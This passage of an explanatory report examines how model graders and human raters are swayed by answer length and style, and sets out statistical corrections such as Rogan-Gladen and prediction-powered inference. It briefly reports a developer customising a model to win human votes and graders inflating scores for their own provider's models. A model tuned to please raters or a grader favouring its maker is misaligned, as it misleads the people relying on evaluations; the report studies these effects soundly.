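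| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling errors, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammar errors, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowd workers rated a long answer with major errors above a short correct one, by a margin that implies the long answer would win 58% of comparisons between the two. The experts rated the short correct answer well above the long one. GPT-4 also ranked the short correct answer above the one with major errors, but below the one with minor errors.

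People and models differ most on grammar. Both models ranked the answer with bad grammar and no factual errors below the answer with major factual errors, while the experts rated it more than 200 points higher. A developer would have found the problem by checking GPT-4 against the experts, but would have learned little from the crowd workers, who rated the two answers almost equally.

The preference for length is harder to call a mistake, because the instructions listed level of detail as a criterion and a 50-word answer usually has less detail. But accuracy was also a criterion, and the crowd workers' choice is hard to defend under any reading of the instructions.

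Their votes may also have been close to random. Each comparison got only about one crowd vote, and the ratings stayed near the starting value of 1000. Cohen's kappa between crowd workers and experts was 0.08, barely above chance. GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed with each other (0.51) far more than either did with people, and both made the mistake about grammar. The expert ratings are also noisy, since they rest on about 33 comparisons per type of answer.

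### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji then had GPT-4 judge accuracy, helpfulness and language in separate calls instead of giving a single verdict. On accuracy, it rated the short correct answer at 1158 and the long one with minor errors at 993, reversing its earlier ranking. It also moved the answer with bad grammar above the one with major factual errors, 1018 to 794.

People improved less than GPT-4. Crowd workers rated a short correct answer (963) barely higher for accuracy than a short one with major errors (955). Experts gave the long correct answer 1180 for accuracy and the short correct answer 1040, while GPT-4's scores for the same two answers differed by only 42 points. With so few expert comparisons, some of the experts' 140-point gap may be chance, but it suggests that length can influence people's ratings even when they are asked only about accuracy.

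GPT-4 and Claude-1 are long out of date, so their ratings are weak evidence about current graders. The results for human raters have not become outdated in the same way.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, with no rubric. In August 2024, the group that then ran the site published a way to estimate how much style affects those votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI system a strength β and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds four terms:

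log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The z terms compare the two answers on length in tokens, headers, bold phrases and lists. Each is the difference divided by the sum, (A − B) / (A + B), which the researchers then put on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the comparison proportional, so a 20-token gap counts for more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (a ratio of 0.33) than between answers of 520 and 500 (0.02). The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together, and the leaderboard ranks the systems by strength alone.

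Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise matched answer has about a 56% chance of winning. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with many lists tend to be long.

The adjustment moved some systems a long way. These are the ranks before and after controlling for all four features:

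| System | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The top system stayed in place, but two small models that had ranked alongside much larger ones dropped sharply. That fits the view that voters reward presentation. However, LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and, like other regressions on ordinary outputs, can't easily separate length from quality. A worked explanation, for example, makes an answer both longer and better. The researchers said they hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown.

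In 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, added controls for emoji counts and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a similar length coefficient, 0.2381. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54%, and LMArena suggests that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. In those cases, controlling for tone would discount something the user wanted.

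Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking after this adjustment, while Claude 3.7 rose. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the Llama version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers can therefore train a system towards what voters like, just as they can train one towards a model grader.

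The site, now called Arena, still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of its Bradley–Terry model. Its staff still maintained a style-controlled text ranking as a public dataset in 2026, when a user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent model was missing from it. The human-vote rankings in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also control for length and markdown, as well as for how long an answer takes to load.

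Arena has since found two biases unrelated to an answer's content. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns of the chat. Arena added a regression term for each bias in May. The left-side advantage is clear evidence of human error, since Arena samples the models at random. Voters who favoured the same company could partly have been favouring a consistent conversation.

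### Sixteen law professors

Voters on a public site may know little about the topic, but *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a working paper by Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), studied experts. Sixteen contract law professors from 14 American law schools wrote questions of the kind students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor answered ten, spending at most about three minutes on each. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that drew on the professors' shared casebook, each answered all 40.

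The professors then made 2,918 comparisons without knowing who had written the answers. Each time, they had to choose the answer they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI answer to a colleague's in about 75% of cases, and flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers.

The design removed some differences in style. The prompts banned bullet points and asked for 50 to 108 words, the range that covered the middle half of the professors' sample answers. The researchers also standardised typography and randomised which answer appeared on the left. They left in phrases such as "great question" because the professors had used them as often as an AI tutor might.

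To see how much style still mattered, Salinas and colleagues predicted each choice from seven features that a program can measure:

| Feature | Coefficient | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.634 | Yes |
| Confident tone | +0.060 | No |
| Reasoning nuance | +0.018 | No |
| Structural organisation | −0.006 | No |
| Legal anchors | −0.058 | No |
| Clarity (a reading-ease formula) | −0.262 | Yes |
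| Pedagogical support (questions and scaffolding) | −0.371 | Yes |

Even among short answers, professors tended to choose the longer one. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other has a 65% chance of being chosen, all else being equal. Professors didn't significantly favour confident wording, and they tended to choose text that was harder to read.

The researchers grouped the comparisons by the AI win rate these features predicted. The AI answers won more often than predicted, and the gap was largest in the group with the lowest predicted rate. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the features explain only part of the preference and suggest that the rest probably comes from content.

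The regression supports that conclusion for the seven features it includes. It has no term for who wrote the answer, so if the AI answers were both longer and better, the length coefficient includes some of the effect of quality, and the prediction from style is probably too high. The AI answers still did better than predicted. But the features don't measure fluency. Professors writing quickly may have produced clumsy sentences, which standardising the typography wouldn't fix, so some of the AI answers' unexplained advantage could come from more fluent writing.

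The study's evidence of a shared professional standard doesn't settle this either. Professors who judged the same pair agreed about 65% to 77% of the time, depending on the type of question. Salinas and colleagues compare this with the lowest agreement arithmetically possible given how often the AI answer won, which is an undemanding baseline. Two professors who each independently chose the AI answer 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²). Agreement was clearly higher than that on policy questions, but it was about 65% on hypothetical cases. A shared taste for longer answers would also raise agreement.

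The researchers then used these judgments to validate a model grader. Llama 4 Maverick matched the majority of the other professors about as often as the most typical professor did, so they had it judge 42,652 more comparisons, some with answers from newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. If the professors reward length for its own sake, a grader that does the same will pass this validation more easily.

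### Making human ratings a better check

Hiring experts is the most obvious remedy, and it helps most with factual errors. Wu and Aji's experts penalized major errors that the crowd workers did not. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a committee of examiners and a GPT-4o grader marked legal analyses that language models had written for a Polish qualifying exam. GPT-4o gave much higher marks than the committee, mainly because it rated the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic more highly. Crowd workers might not have revealed this disagreement. But expertise doesn't remove the preference for length, as the law professors and, to a lesser degree, the Rwandan doctors showed.

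More time might help too. Wu and Aji made crowd workers wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict, while the experts took about two minutes per comparison. In a trial run, the law professors took about 45 seconds per pair, which leaves little time to think after reading two 90-word answers at ordinary speed. However, they saw pairs on the same question together, so they soon recognized some of the answers. None of these studies varied the time for the same raters. Wu and Aji's experts had more time and more education than the crowd workers, so either could explain why they caught more errors.

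Fact-checking tools and reference answers should make raters rely less on how convincing an answer sounds, much as the experts' answers helped GPT-4o grade finance questions. These studies didn't test this directly, which would mean having the same people rate the same answers with and without the tools.

Asking raters about correctness and presentation separately takes little extra work and makes the results easier to interpret, even when it doesn't fully remove style's influence. If a rater gives a rewrite the same mark for correctness as the original but a higher one for clarity, researchers can see that the change in style affected only the clarity score.

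In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), examiners who marked anonymous scripts from an Indian legal exam often commented that they suspected an AI had written the scripts. Such suspicion could lead raters to mark the style down if they dislike AI writing, or up if they trust it.

The most useful test gives people the same originals, rewrites and rubric that the grader saw. For single-answer grading, each rater should see only one version of an answer, assigned at random, because a rater who sees both may remember the first score and repeat it. For pairwise grading, raters should see both versions in random order and be allowed to declare ties if the grader could. This design measures human sensitivity to style more directly than a regression on ordinary answers does. Salinas and colleagues also propose randomising the style of answers as a next step.

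### The four possible results

Suppose reviewers have confirmed that the rewrites keep their substance. The grader's average score then either moves or doesn't, and so does the human average:

| Grader | People | Most likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Don't move | Style effect in the grader | Whether the human sample could detect a shift of the same size |
| Doesn't move | Don't move | No important style effect | Equivalence tests, and whether the grader notices real changes in quality |
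| Doesn't move | Move | People are swayed, or the grader misses a real improvement | What the raters thought had changed |
| Moves | Move | Shared style effect, or better presentation that deserves credit | Whether the rubric rewards what changed |

The clearest evidence of a style effect is a rewrite that changes the model grader's judgments but not people's. In *Know Thy Judge*, retelling dangerous answers as stories changed the graders' verdicts but hardly affected people's. Soumik's two annotators also had a much weaker preference for markdown than most of his graders, but two people are too few to establish a difference. People have to score enough pairs to show whether their response to the rewrite differs from the grader's. If the differences between human scores for the two versions have a standard deviation of one point, 100 pairs give a margin of about ±0.2 points. That is enough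 to distinguish people from a grader whose scores changed by 0.6, but not from one whose scores changed by 0.15.

If neither changes, the grader may be sound, or it may respond to very little, like the review-trained model whose scores collapsed in the tests by Ji and colleagues. Testing it on rewrites with a planted error can show which is true.

When a rewrite changes the human ratings but not the grader's score, the grader may be judging better than the people. Some graders, for instance, could reward padding less than crowd workers do. But the rewrite may also have improved the answer in a way that only the people recognized, such as by putting a warning where a patient would see it. The raters' written reasons, or a second group of experts, can help show which explanation is right.

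Results are hardest to interpret when a rewrite changes both the grader's score and the human score, and the right reading depends on what the score is meant to measure. Suppose breaking a dense paragraph of medical advice into numbered steps raises the grader's score by 0.6 points and the human score by 0.4. If the rubric covers usefulness to patients, the human raters may be right that the new version is better, and only the extra 0.2 points look like a style effect. If the rubric covers only medical accuracy, and a reference answer confirms that both versions are equally accurate, the full 0.6 is a style effect and the raters have made a similar mistake. Subtracting the human shift would then hide two-thirds of the grader's error.

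People may like a format that doesn't improve their understanding, so their ratings don't always show whether better presentation helps. Researchers can test that by giving each version to different readers and checking whether they can, for example, state the right dose or find the step that requires a doctor. If readers of the numbered version make fewer mistakes, a rubric for patient advice should reward the numbering.

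## Correcting scores with a human-rated sample

A developer with human ratings for a few hundred answers can measure the grader's errors on them and use the result to correct its scores on thousands of answers that nobody read. The regression in *Skewed Score* describes how a grader and people differ, while two simpler methods directly estimate a corrected pass rate or average.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan-Gladen estimate

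A grader that marks answers as right or wrong can fail right answers or pass wrong ones. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails. Suppose people label 150 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. They mark 100 as right, of which the grader passed 90, and 50 as wrong, of which it failed 40. The sensitivity is then 0.90 and the specificity 0.80.

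The answers that the grader passes are a mixture of right ones and wrong ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

For a system that is right 60% of the time, the grader passes 54% of all answers correctly and another 8% by mistake, so the observed rate is 62%. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

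and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.42 / 0.70, or 60%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that for a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the raw pass rate is too high for any system that is right less than 75% of the time, and too low for any system that is right more often than that.

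The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the difference between how often the grader passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that passes right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, and its verdicts give no information about which answers are right. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies sampling errors.

The formula can also fail when the sample contains too few mistakes. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating* (2026) used a grader to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the estimate of specificity came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied agents that handle customer transactions, the grader flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, so there were no flagged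 defects to correct.

### Prediction-powered inference

The other method skips sensitivity and specificity and estimates the grader's average error directly:

corrected mean = mean grader score on all answers + mean of (human score − grader score) on the rated sample

Suppose the grader passes 62% of 10,000 answers, and people rate a random 100 of the 10,000. If people pass 60 of those 100 and the grader passes 62, the average difference (human minus grader) is −0.02. Adding that to the grader's 62% gives a corrected rate of 60%. The same calculation works for scores from 1 to 10. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI).

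A later version, PPI++, adds a weight w:

corrected mean = human mean on the sample + w × (grader mean on all answers − grader mean on the sample)

With w = 1 the estimate is ordinary PPI, and with w = 0 it is the average human score, with no input from the grader. PPI++ uses the w that minimizes the variance of the estimate, so a poor grader has little influence on the result.

Both versions correct the average but not individual verdicts. In the recommender study, the grader made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled and left a net error of only −0.04.

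### Bias and interval width

In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels, 95% confidence intervals that treated the grader as correct almost never contained the true rate. Intervals around the Rogan-Gladen estimate contained it close to 95% of the time. They also tested the method on human votes for six chatbots from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, as the grader. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate similar chatbots. The study also treated the human votes as the truth, so the correction could not remove any preference for length among the voters.

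Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared PPI with Rogan-Gladen in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that PPI has a smaller variance in large samples, and in their simulations it also had less bias and more efficient intervals.

The difference can be large in practice. Suppose people rate 625 random answers from the system above, 375 right and 250 wrong, and the grader scores so many more that its own pass rate has almost no sampling error. The variance formulas in the two papers then give these 95% margins:

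| Method | Margin on the true rate |
|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | ±3.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.8 points |
| PPI | ±2.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.7 points |

Rogan-Gladen does no better here than averaging the human ratings. It uses the sample only to estimate the grader's error rates and doesn't use the fact that 60% of the sampled answers were right. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for Rogan-Gladen to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task for the grader.

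Rogan-Gladen ignores the sample's pass rate, which helps when the sample isn't random. Developers often collect hard or faulty answers on purpose to study a grader's mistakes. If only 25% of the rated answers are right, the grader in the example passes 37.5% of them, so PPI subtracts 12.5 points and gives 49.5%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 60%, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations. PPI is therefore the better choice for a fresh random sample, and Rogan-Gladen for a sample whose mix of right and wrong answers differs from the full set's.

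### One correction for two systems

When an evaluation compares two systems, the most important question is whether the grader makes errors at the same rates on both. If it does, its error is non-differential, and the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by J. A real gap of 10 points shrinks to 7 when J is 0.7, but the better system still comes out ahead. If the error rates differ between systems, the scores can show a gap where none exists or reverse a real one.

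Suppose system A writes plain answers and system B writes polished ones, and both are right 60% of the time. The grader is slightly more likely to pass a right answer if it is polished, and much more likely to pass a wrong one:

| | A (plain) | B (polished) |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Observed rate | 62% | 71% |
| Agreement with human labels | 86% | 83% |

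B appears to lead by nine points. Three come from its right answers (5% of 60%) and six from its wrong ones (15% of 40%). The agreement figures don't show this, and agreement is slightly lower for the system the grader favours.

A developer who pools the human labels, with equal numbers from each system, gets a sensitivity of 0.925 and a specificity of 0.725. Here is what each correction returns:

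| Correction | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 71% | 9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, pooled rates | 53% | 67% | 14 points |
| PPI, pooled difference | 55.5% | 64.5% | 9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, each system's own rates | 60% | 60% | None |
| PPI, each system's own difference | 60% | 60% | None |

The pooled Rogan-Gladen correction widens the false gap from nine points to 14, because it assumes that the grader's errors have shrunk a real gap and divides by the pooled J of 0.65. Pooled PPI subtracts 6.5 points from each system, so the false gap stays at nine points. Removing the gap with either plain PPI or Rogan-Gladen requires human ratings of each system's own answers, so the human sample has to cover every system or style in the comparison.

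### Evidence from real comparisons

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested shared corrections on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. The grader saw their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. Fiedler estimated the grader's error rates from Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as a developer might when testing a challenger against an existing system. These are the estimated gaps, Gemma minus Qwen, with Mistral Large as the grader and 95% intervals in brackets:

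| Method | Mathematics, in points | Biology, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw grader scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, own rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, own ratings | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the grader passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The raw scores wrongly put Qwen ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided a confident error, but their interval was too wide to be useful because J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. When the grader is this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled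 questions. There were about 240 of them, and Gemma may have done unusually well on them.

The mathematics result shows the risk of checking for differential error with a significance test. The difference between the grader's J on the two models was not statistically significant, but the shared correction still produced a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. The test had too little data to show that the error rates were close enough to use the same correction for both models.

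Fiedler's study used an older pair of models and only two graders. In the preprint *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) tested newer graders on a decision developers often make, whether a new version of an AI agent is better than the last. Li took public patches from 35 configurations of a coding agent on 250 software issues and chose 20 pairs of successive versions in advance. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini read each issue and patch and decided whether the patch solved the issue. Automated tests supplied the correct answers.

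The graders' error rates varied widely with the agent that wrote the patch. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's. On the same issues, all three graders accepted more failed patches from the stronger agents. The average rank correlation between an agent's success rate and its advantage in false acceptances was 0.82. When one agent moved to a high-effort version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a new scaffold, its success rate on the tests fell by 0.4 points, but its success rate according to GPT-6 Sol's verdicts rose by 9.6 points.

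Li then corrected each new version's score with the error rates from the old one. The average error in the estimated gap rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the correction did worse than the raw scores in 59 of 60 comparisons. In the constructed example, correcting B with A's error rates would give 73%, further from the truth than the uncorrected 71%.

Differential error only partly explains that failure. The graders' J values were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, so the correction would have magnified noise even without it. In simulations where a grader's errors depended only on the issue and on whether the patch worked, reusing the old rates still increased the average error about 1.7-fold. The actual increase was 5.2-fold, which suggests real differences between versions. On a partial set of the patches, Claude Opus 5.5's error rose much less than the other graders', from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

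This doesn't show that style caused the differences. A strong agent's failed patch may look more professional, or its bug may be harder to find. Li tested one form of persuasion by randomly adding the agent's closing message to the patch. The message changed the graders' acceptance of failed patches by −1.5 to +0.6 points, and none of the changes was significant.

The source of the error was easier to find on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Its reward checks only whether the database ends up in the correct state. On retail tasks, the reward put GPT-4o nine points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the grader, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. Claude often called a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbids. The grader cited this rule for 32% of the successful Claude conversations that it rejected, but for none of GPT-4o's. The rule may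 well matter to a business, so the first step is to decide whether the score should include it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders tended to inflate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own provider. This pattern would also make shared corrections unsafe. The paper recommends checking each combination of grader and model against known answers.

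### How many human ratings it takes

The number of truly wrong answers usually determines the cost. The 95% margin on an estimate of specificity from n wrong answers is

margin = 1.96 × √(specificity × (1 − specificity) / n)

Estimating a specificity near 0.8 with a margin of error of 5 points takes 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.05², or about 250, wrong answers. Estimating B's specificity of 0.65 with the same margin takes about 350. With only 50 wrong answers from each system, the margin of error on the difference between their specificities would be about 17 points, so a developer could easily miss the 15-point difference that produced the false gap.

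Nobody knows which answers are wrong until people read them, so finding 250 wrong answers means rating about 625 if a system is right 60% of the time and about 2,500 if it is right 90% of the time. Comparing A with B would take 1,250 ratings, or about $11,500 at the $9.17 per answer that the Rwandan project paid its clinicians. If the systems answered separate random sets of questions, PPI++ would then estimate the gap to within about 4 points and Rogan-Gladen to within about 6, so a real difference of 3 points would remain uncertain.

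Lee and colleagues suggest saving money by dividing the labels unevenly between right and wrong answers. The developer first labels a small pilot, for example ten of each, to get rough error rates, then divides the remaining labels to make the interval as narrow as possible. This requires answers that the developer already knows to be right or wrong. Lee and colleagues also propose estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, then combining the corrected results. If errors depended only on correctness and style, one set of ratings per style could be used to correct scores for several systems. Li's results make that assumption risky, because the graders wrongly accepted some agents' failed patches more often than others', even on the same issues.

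Having people rate both systems' answers to the same questions is usually more efficient, since differences in difficulty then largely cancel. But the grader helps less with such comparisons. Two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so only the few tasks where they differ show which is better. With 80 tasks checked for both versions, Li's 95% interval for the coding agents was 14.9 points wide without the grader and 14.2 with PPI++. Plain PPI widened it to 19.8 because it gave a weak grader full weight. For web agents with expert labels, PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13%.

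Small gaps still take many tasks to detect, even with a better grader. Suppose two versions' results differ on a quarter of tasks and their success rates differ by 5 percentage points. Li calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the gap on future tasks requires about 778 tasks without a grader and 613 with one whose verdicts have a moderate correlation (0.46) with the differences.

### Errors in the labels and changes over time

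Both methods treat the human label as the truth, so any error in it passes into the corrected score. Suppose the raters are also swayed by polish and pass 10% of B's wrong answers. Their labels then put B's accuracy at 64%, and even a perfectly executed correction will return 64%. When raters are forced to choose, the way they break ties also affects the corrected score, and Guerdan and colleagues found that a grader can break ties differently.

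The recommender study showed raters the grader's verdict, which its researchers acknowledge pulls the labels towards the grader. This makes the measured errors, and therefore the correction, too small. Automated tests are sometimes wrong too. Li had GPT-5.5 examine 175 patches that failed the tests but were accepted by most of the graders, and it disagreed with the test result for 41 of them. This is another model's opinion, not a verified error rate, and a planned human review had not yet produced any labels.

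The interval should also include the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a model's sensitivity from 70 labelled pairs and its specificity from 94, then applied them to 65,704 pairs. The study recalculated the result 10,000 times, each time drawing new papers and new error rates, so the interval reflects both sources of uncertainty. The correction still assumes that the error rates are the same across all the pairs.

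A correction needs updating when the grader, the rubric or the writing style of the graded system changes. If a developer replaces the grader, the human ratings are still valid, and running the new grader on the same answers gives its error rates. This step matters even for a minor update, as the 133-point drop between two versions of Claude Sonnet on the Brazilian essays showed. A new rubric changes what counts as right, so people have to rate the answers again. If the graded system starts to write differently, people have to rate a new sample of its answers.

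Some monitoring tools regrade a fixed set of human-rated answers and raise an alarm if the verdicts change. This can detect a change in the grader, but not how the grader responds to a new system's style, because the fixed answers don't reflect that style. Li therefore recommends that people or tests check a random sample of both versions' current outputs at each release. Li suggests a minimum of roughly 40 tasks for a reliable interval, and many more if the gap is small.

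## What published validations report and which thresholds they use

Few published model-graded results come with as many human ratings as those calculations call for, and many reports omit basic facts about the ratings they do have. According to Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given*, an analysis of 284 papers on long-form text generation found that more than half didn't say whether their human raters agreed with one another, and fewer than a third explained how the raters settled disagreements. Readers can't interpret how often a grader matches people without knowing how often the people matched each other. A grader that matches people on 85% of answers is excellent if the people matched each other on 86%, but poor if they matched on 98%.

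Several groups have proposed pass marks that would replace this kind of guesswork with a yes-or-no decision.

### Correlation first, then kappa

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 models at NVIDIA as graders on a simple task, comparing an answer with a reference. The answers came from four other models, which used retrieved documents for some of the questions. Three expert annotators scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. Each grader scored every answer twice, with the order of the answer and the reference swapped the second time, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

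To pass the first step, a grader's scores must have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. This threshold comes from the convention of describing correlations above 0.80 as "very strong". Thirty-six models passed.

The second step exists because correlation ignores harshness. Han and colleagues give the example of a grader that always scores about 0.3 points too low, which could have a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. They therefore compute

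z = (grader's average kappa with the three people − average kappa between people) / standard deviation of the kappas between people

and call a grader human-like if z is between −1 and 1. The stated average between people is 0.801. Twenty-three models were human-like, and four scored above 1, which the paper calls super-consistent. Newer models have since replaced the closed ones in the test, which included GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the chat version of GPT-5.

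The reported z-scores don't match the stated average. The text gives a kappa range of 0.781 to 0.816 for models within the band, but the results include human-like models with kappas as low as 0.765, and one with a kappa of 0.780 has a z-score of almost zero. The z-scores seem to use a human average near 0.78, which, according to the paper, is recalculated for each grader. Only about 11 of the 27 passing models fall in the stated range, so a 0.02 shift in the baseline changes the result for more than half of them.

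The band also depends on a standard deviation calculated from three numbers, the kappas of the three pairs of human annotators. If one annotator is careless, the kappas spread out, the band widens and more graders pass.

Neither step would reveal a style effect, because both pool the answers from all four models, and all four were also among the graders. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest z-score. It may be good at the task, but the two steps could not distinguish that from a tendency to give higher scores to answers in its own style. The reference answers do leave less room for style to affect scores than an open-ended task would.

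### Doing better than one of the human raters

The alternative annotator test checks whether a model grader represents a group of human raters better than one of those raters does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) introduced it in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* because there was no established rule for deciding whether, for example, an F1 score of 0.6 was good enough to replace people (F1 balances false alarms against missed cases). The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 rated items.

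The test leaves out one rater at a time. For each item, it compares the grader and the left-out rater by how closely each matches the remaining raters, and produces two numbers:

- ρ_grader, the share of items on which the grader matches them at least as well as the left-out rater does
- ρ_human, the share on which the left-out rater matches them at least as well as the grader does

Ties count towards both ρ_grader and ρ_human. The grader beats a rater if ρ_grader is significantly larger than ρ_human − ε, where ε allows for the extra cost of hiring people. The grader passes if it beats at least half the raters after a correction for multiple tests. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter cut-off where more is at stake.

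The allowance, ε, can decide the outcome. Suppose that on 100 items the grader is closer to the other raters on 15, the left-out rater is closer on 20 and the rest are ties. Ties count for both, so ρ_grader is 0.80 and ρ_human is 0.85. The grader beats this rater with ε = 0.2 (t ≈ −2.5), although it was closer less often, but not with ε = 0.1 (t ≈ −0.8). A report that a grader "passed" therefore needs to state ε.

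On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one of four prompting techniques. This probably overstates how well a grader would do in practice, because the researchers counted the best of many combinations, and a developer would have to choose a model and technique before seeing the results. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are out of date.

A grader with a clear style preference can pass this test, because the test counts the grader's mistakes regardless of which answers they fall on. Take the earlier example of a grader that disagreed with people on 10 of 100 answers, always in favour of polish. Suppose each of three human raters also makes mistakes on 10% of answers, but at random. On average, the grader then agrees with the other raters as often as each rater does. With 100 answers and ε = 0.1, the expected t statistic is about −2.6 against each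 rater, and the grader would usually pass.

Few projects have the same people rate every item, and *AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't require it. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws a fixed number of human ratings for each one and replaces one of them with the grader's rating. The grader passes if agreement within these mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than within all-human panels. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in about half of the setups, depending mainly on the task. The test still relies on overall agreement, so a grader that favors style over substance could pass.

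### Limits from essay scoring

Testing companies were scoring essays by computer long before AI developers used language models as graders, and they have more experience with thresholds. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) lists agreement with human scores as one of five kinds of evidence. The others are whether the scoring method suits the purpose of the test, how the scores relate to independent measures, whether they hold up across tasks and test forms, and how they affect the population and its subgroups.

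Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a memorandum from the testing company ETS, set out the numerical limits that became common practice from that framework:

| Statistic | Limit | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa or correlation between machine and human scores | At least 0.70 | Scores that mostly reflect something other than the human rating |
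| Drop in weighted kappa, compared with agreement between two people | Less than 0.10 | A machine that is clearly worse than a second human rater |
| Difference between mean scores, in standard deviations | Less than 0.15 | A machine that is too harsh or too lenient |

The threshold is 0.70 because its square is about 0.5, so the scoring model accounts for roughly half the variation in scores and the other half is error. Style could account for much of that error.

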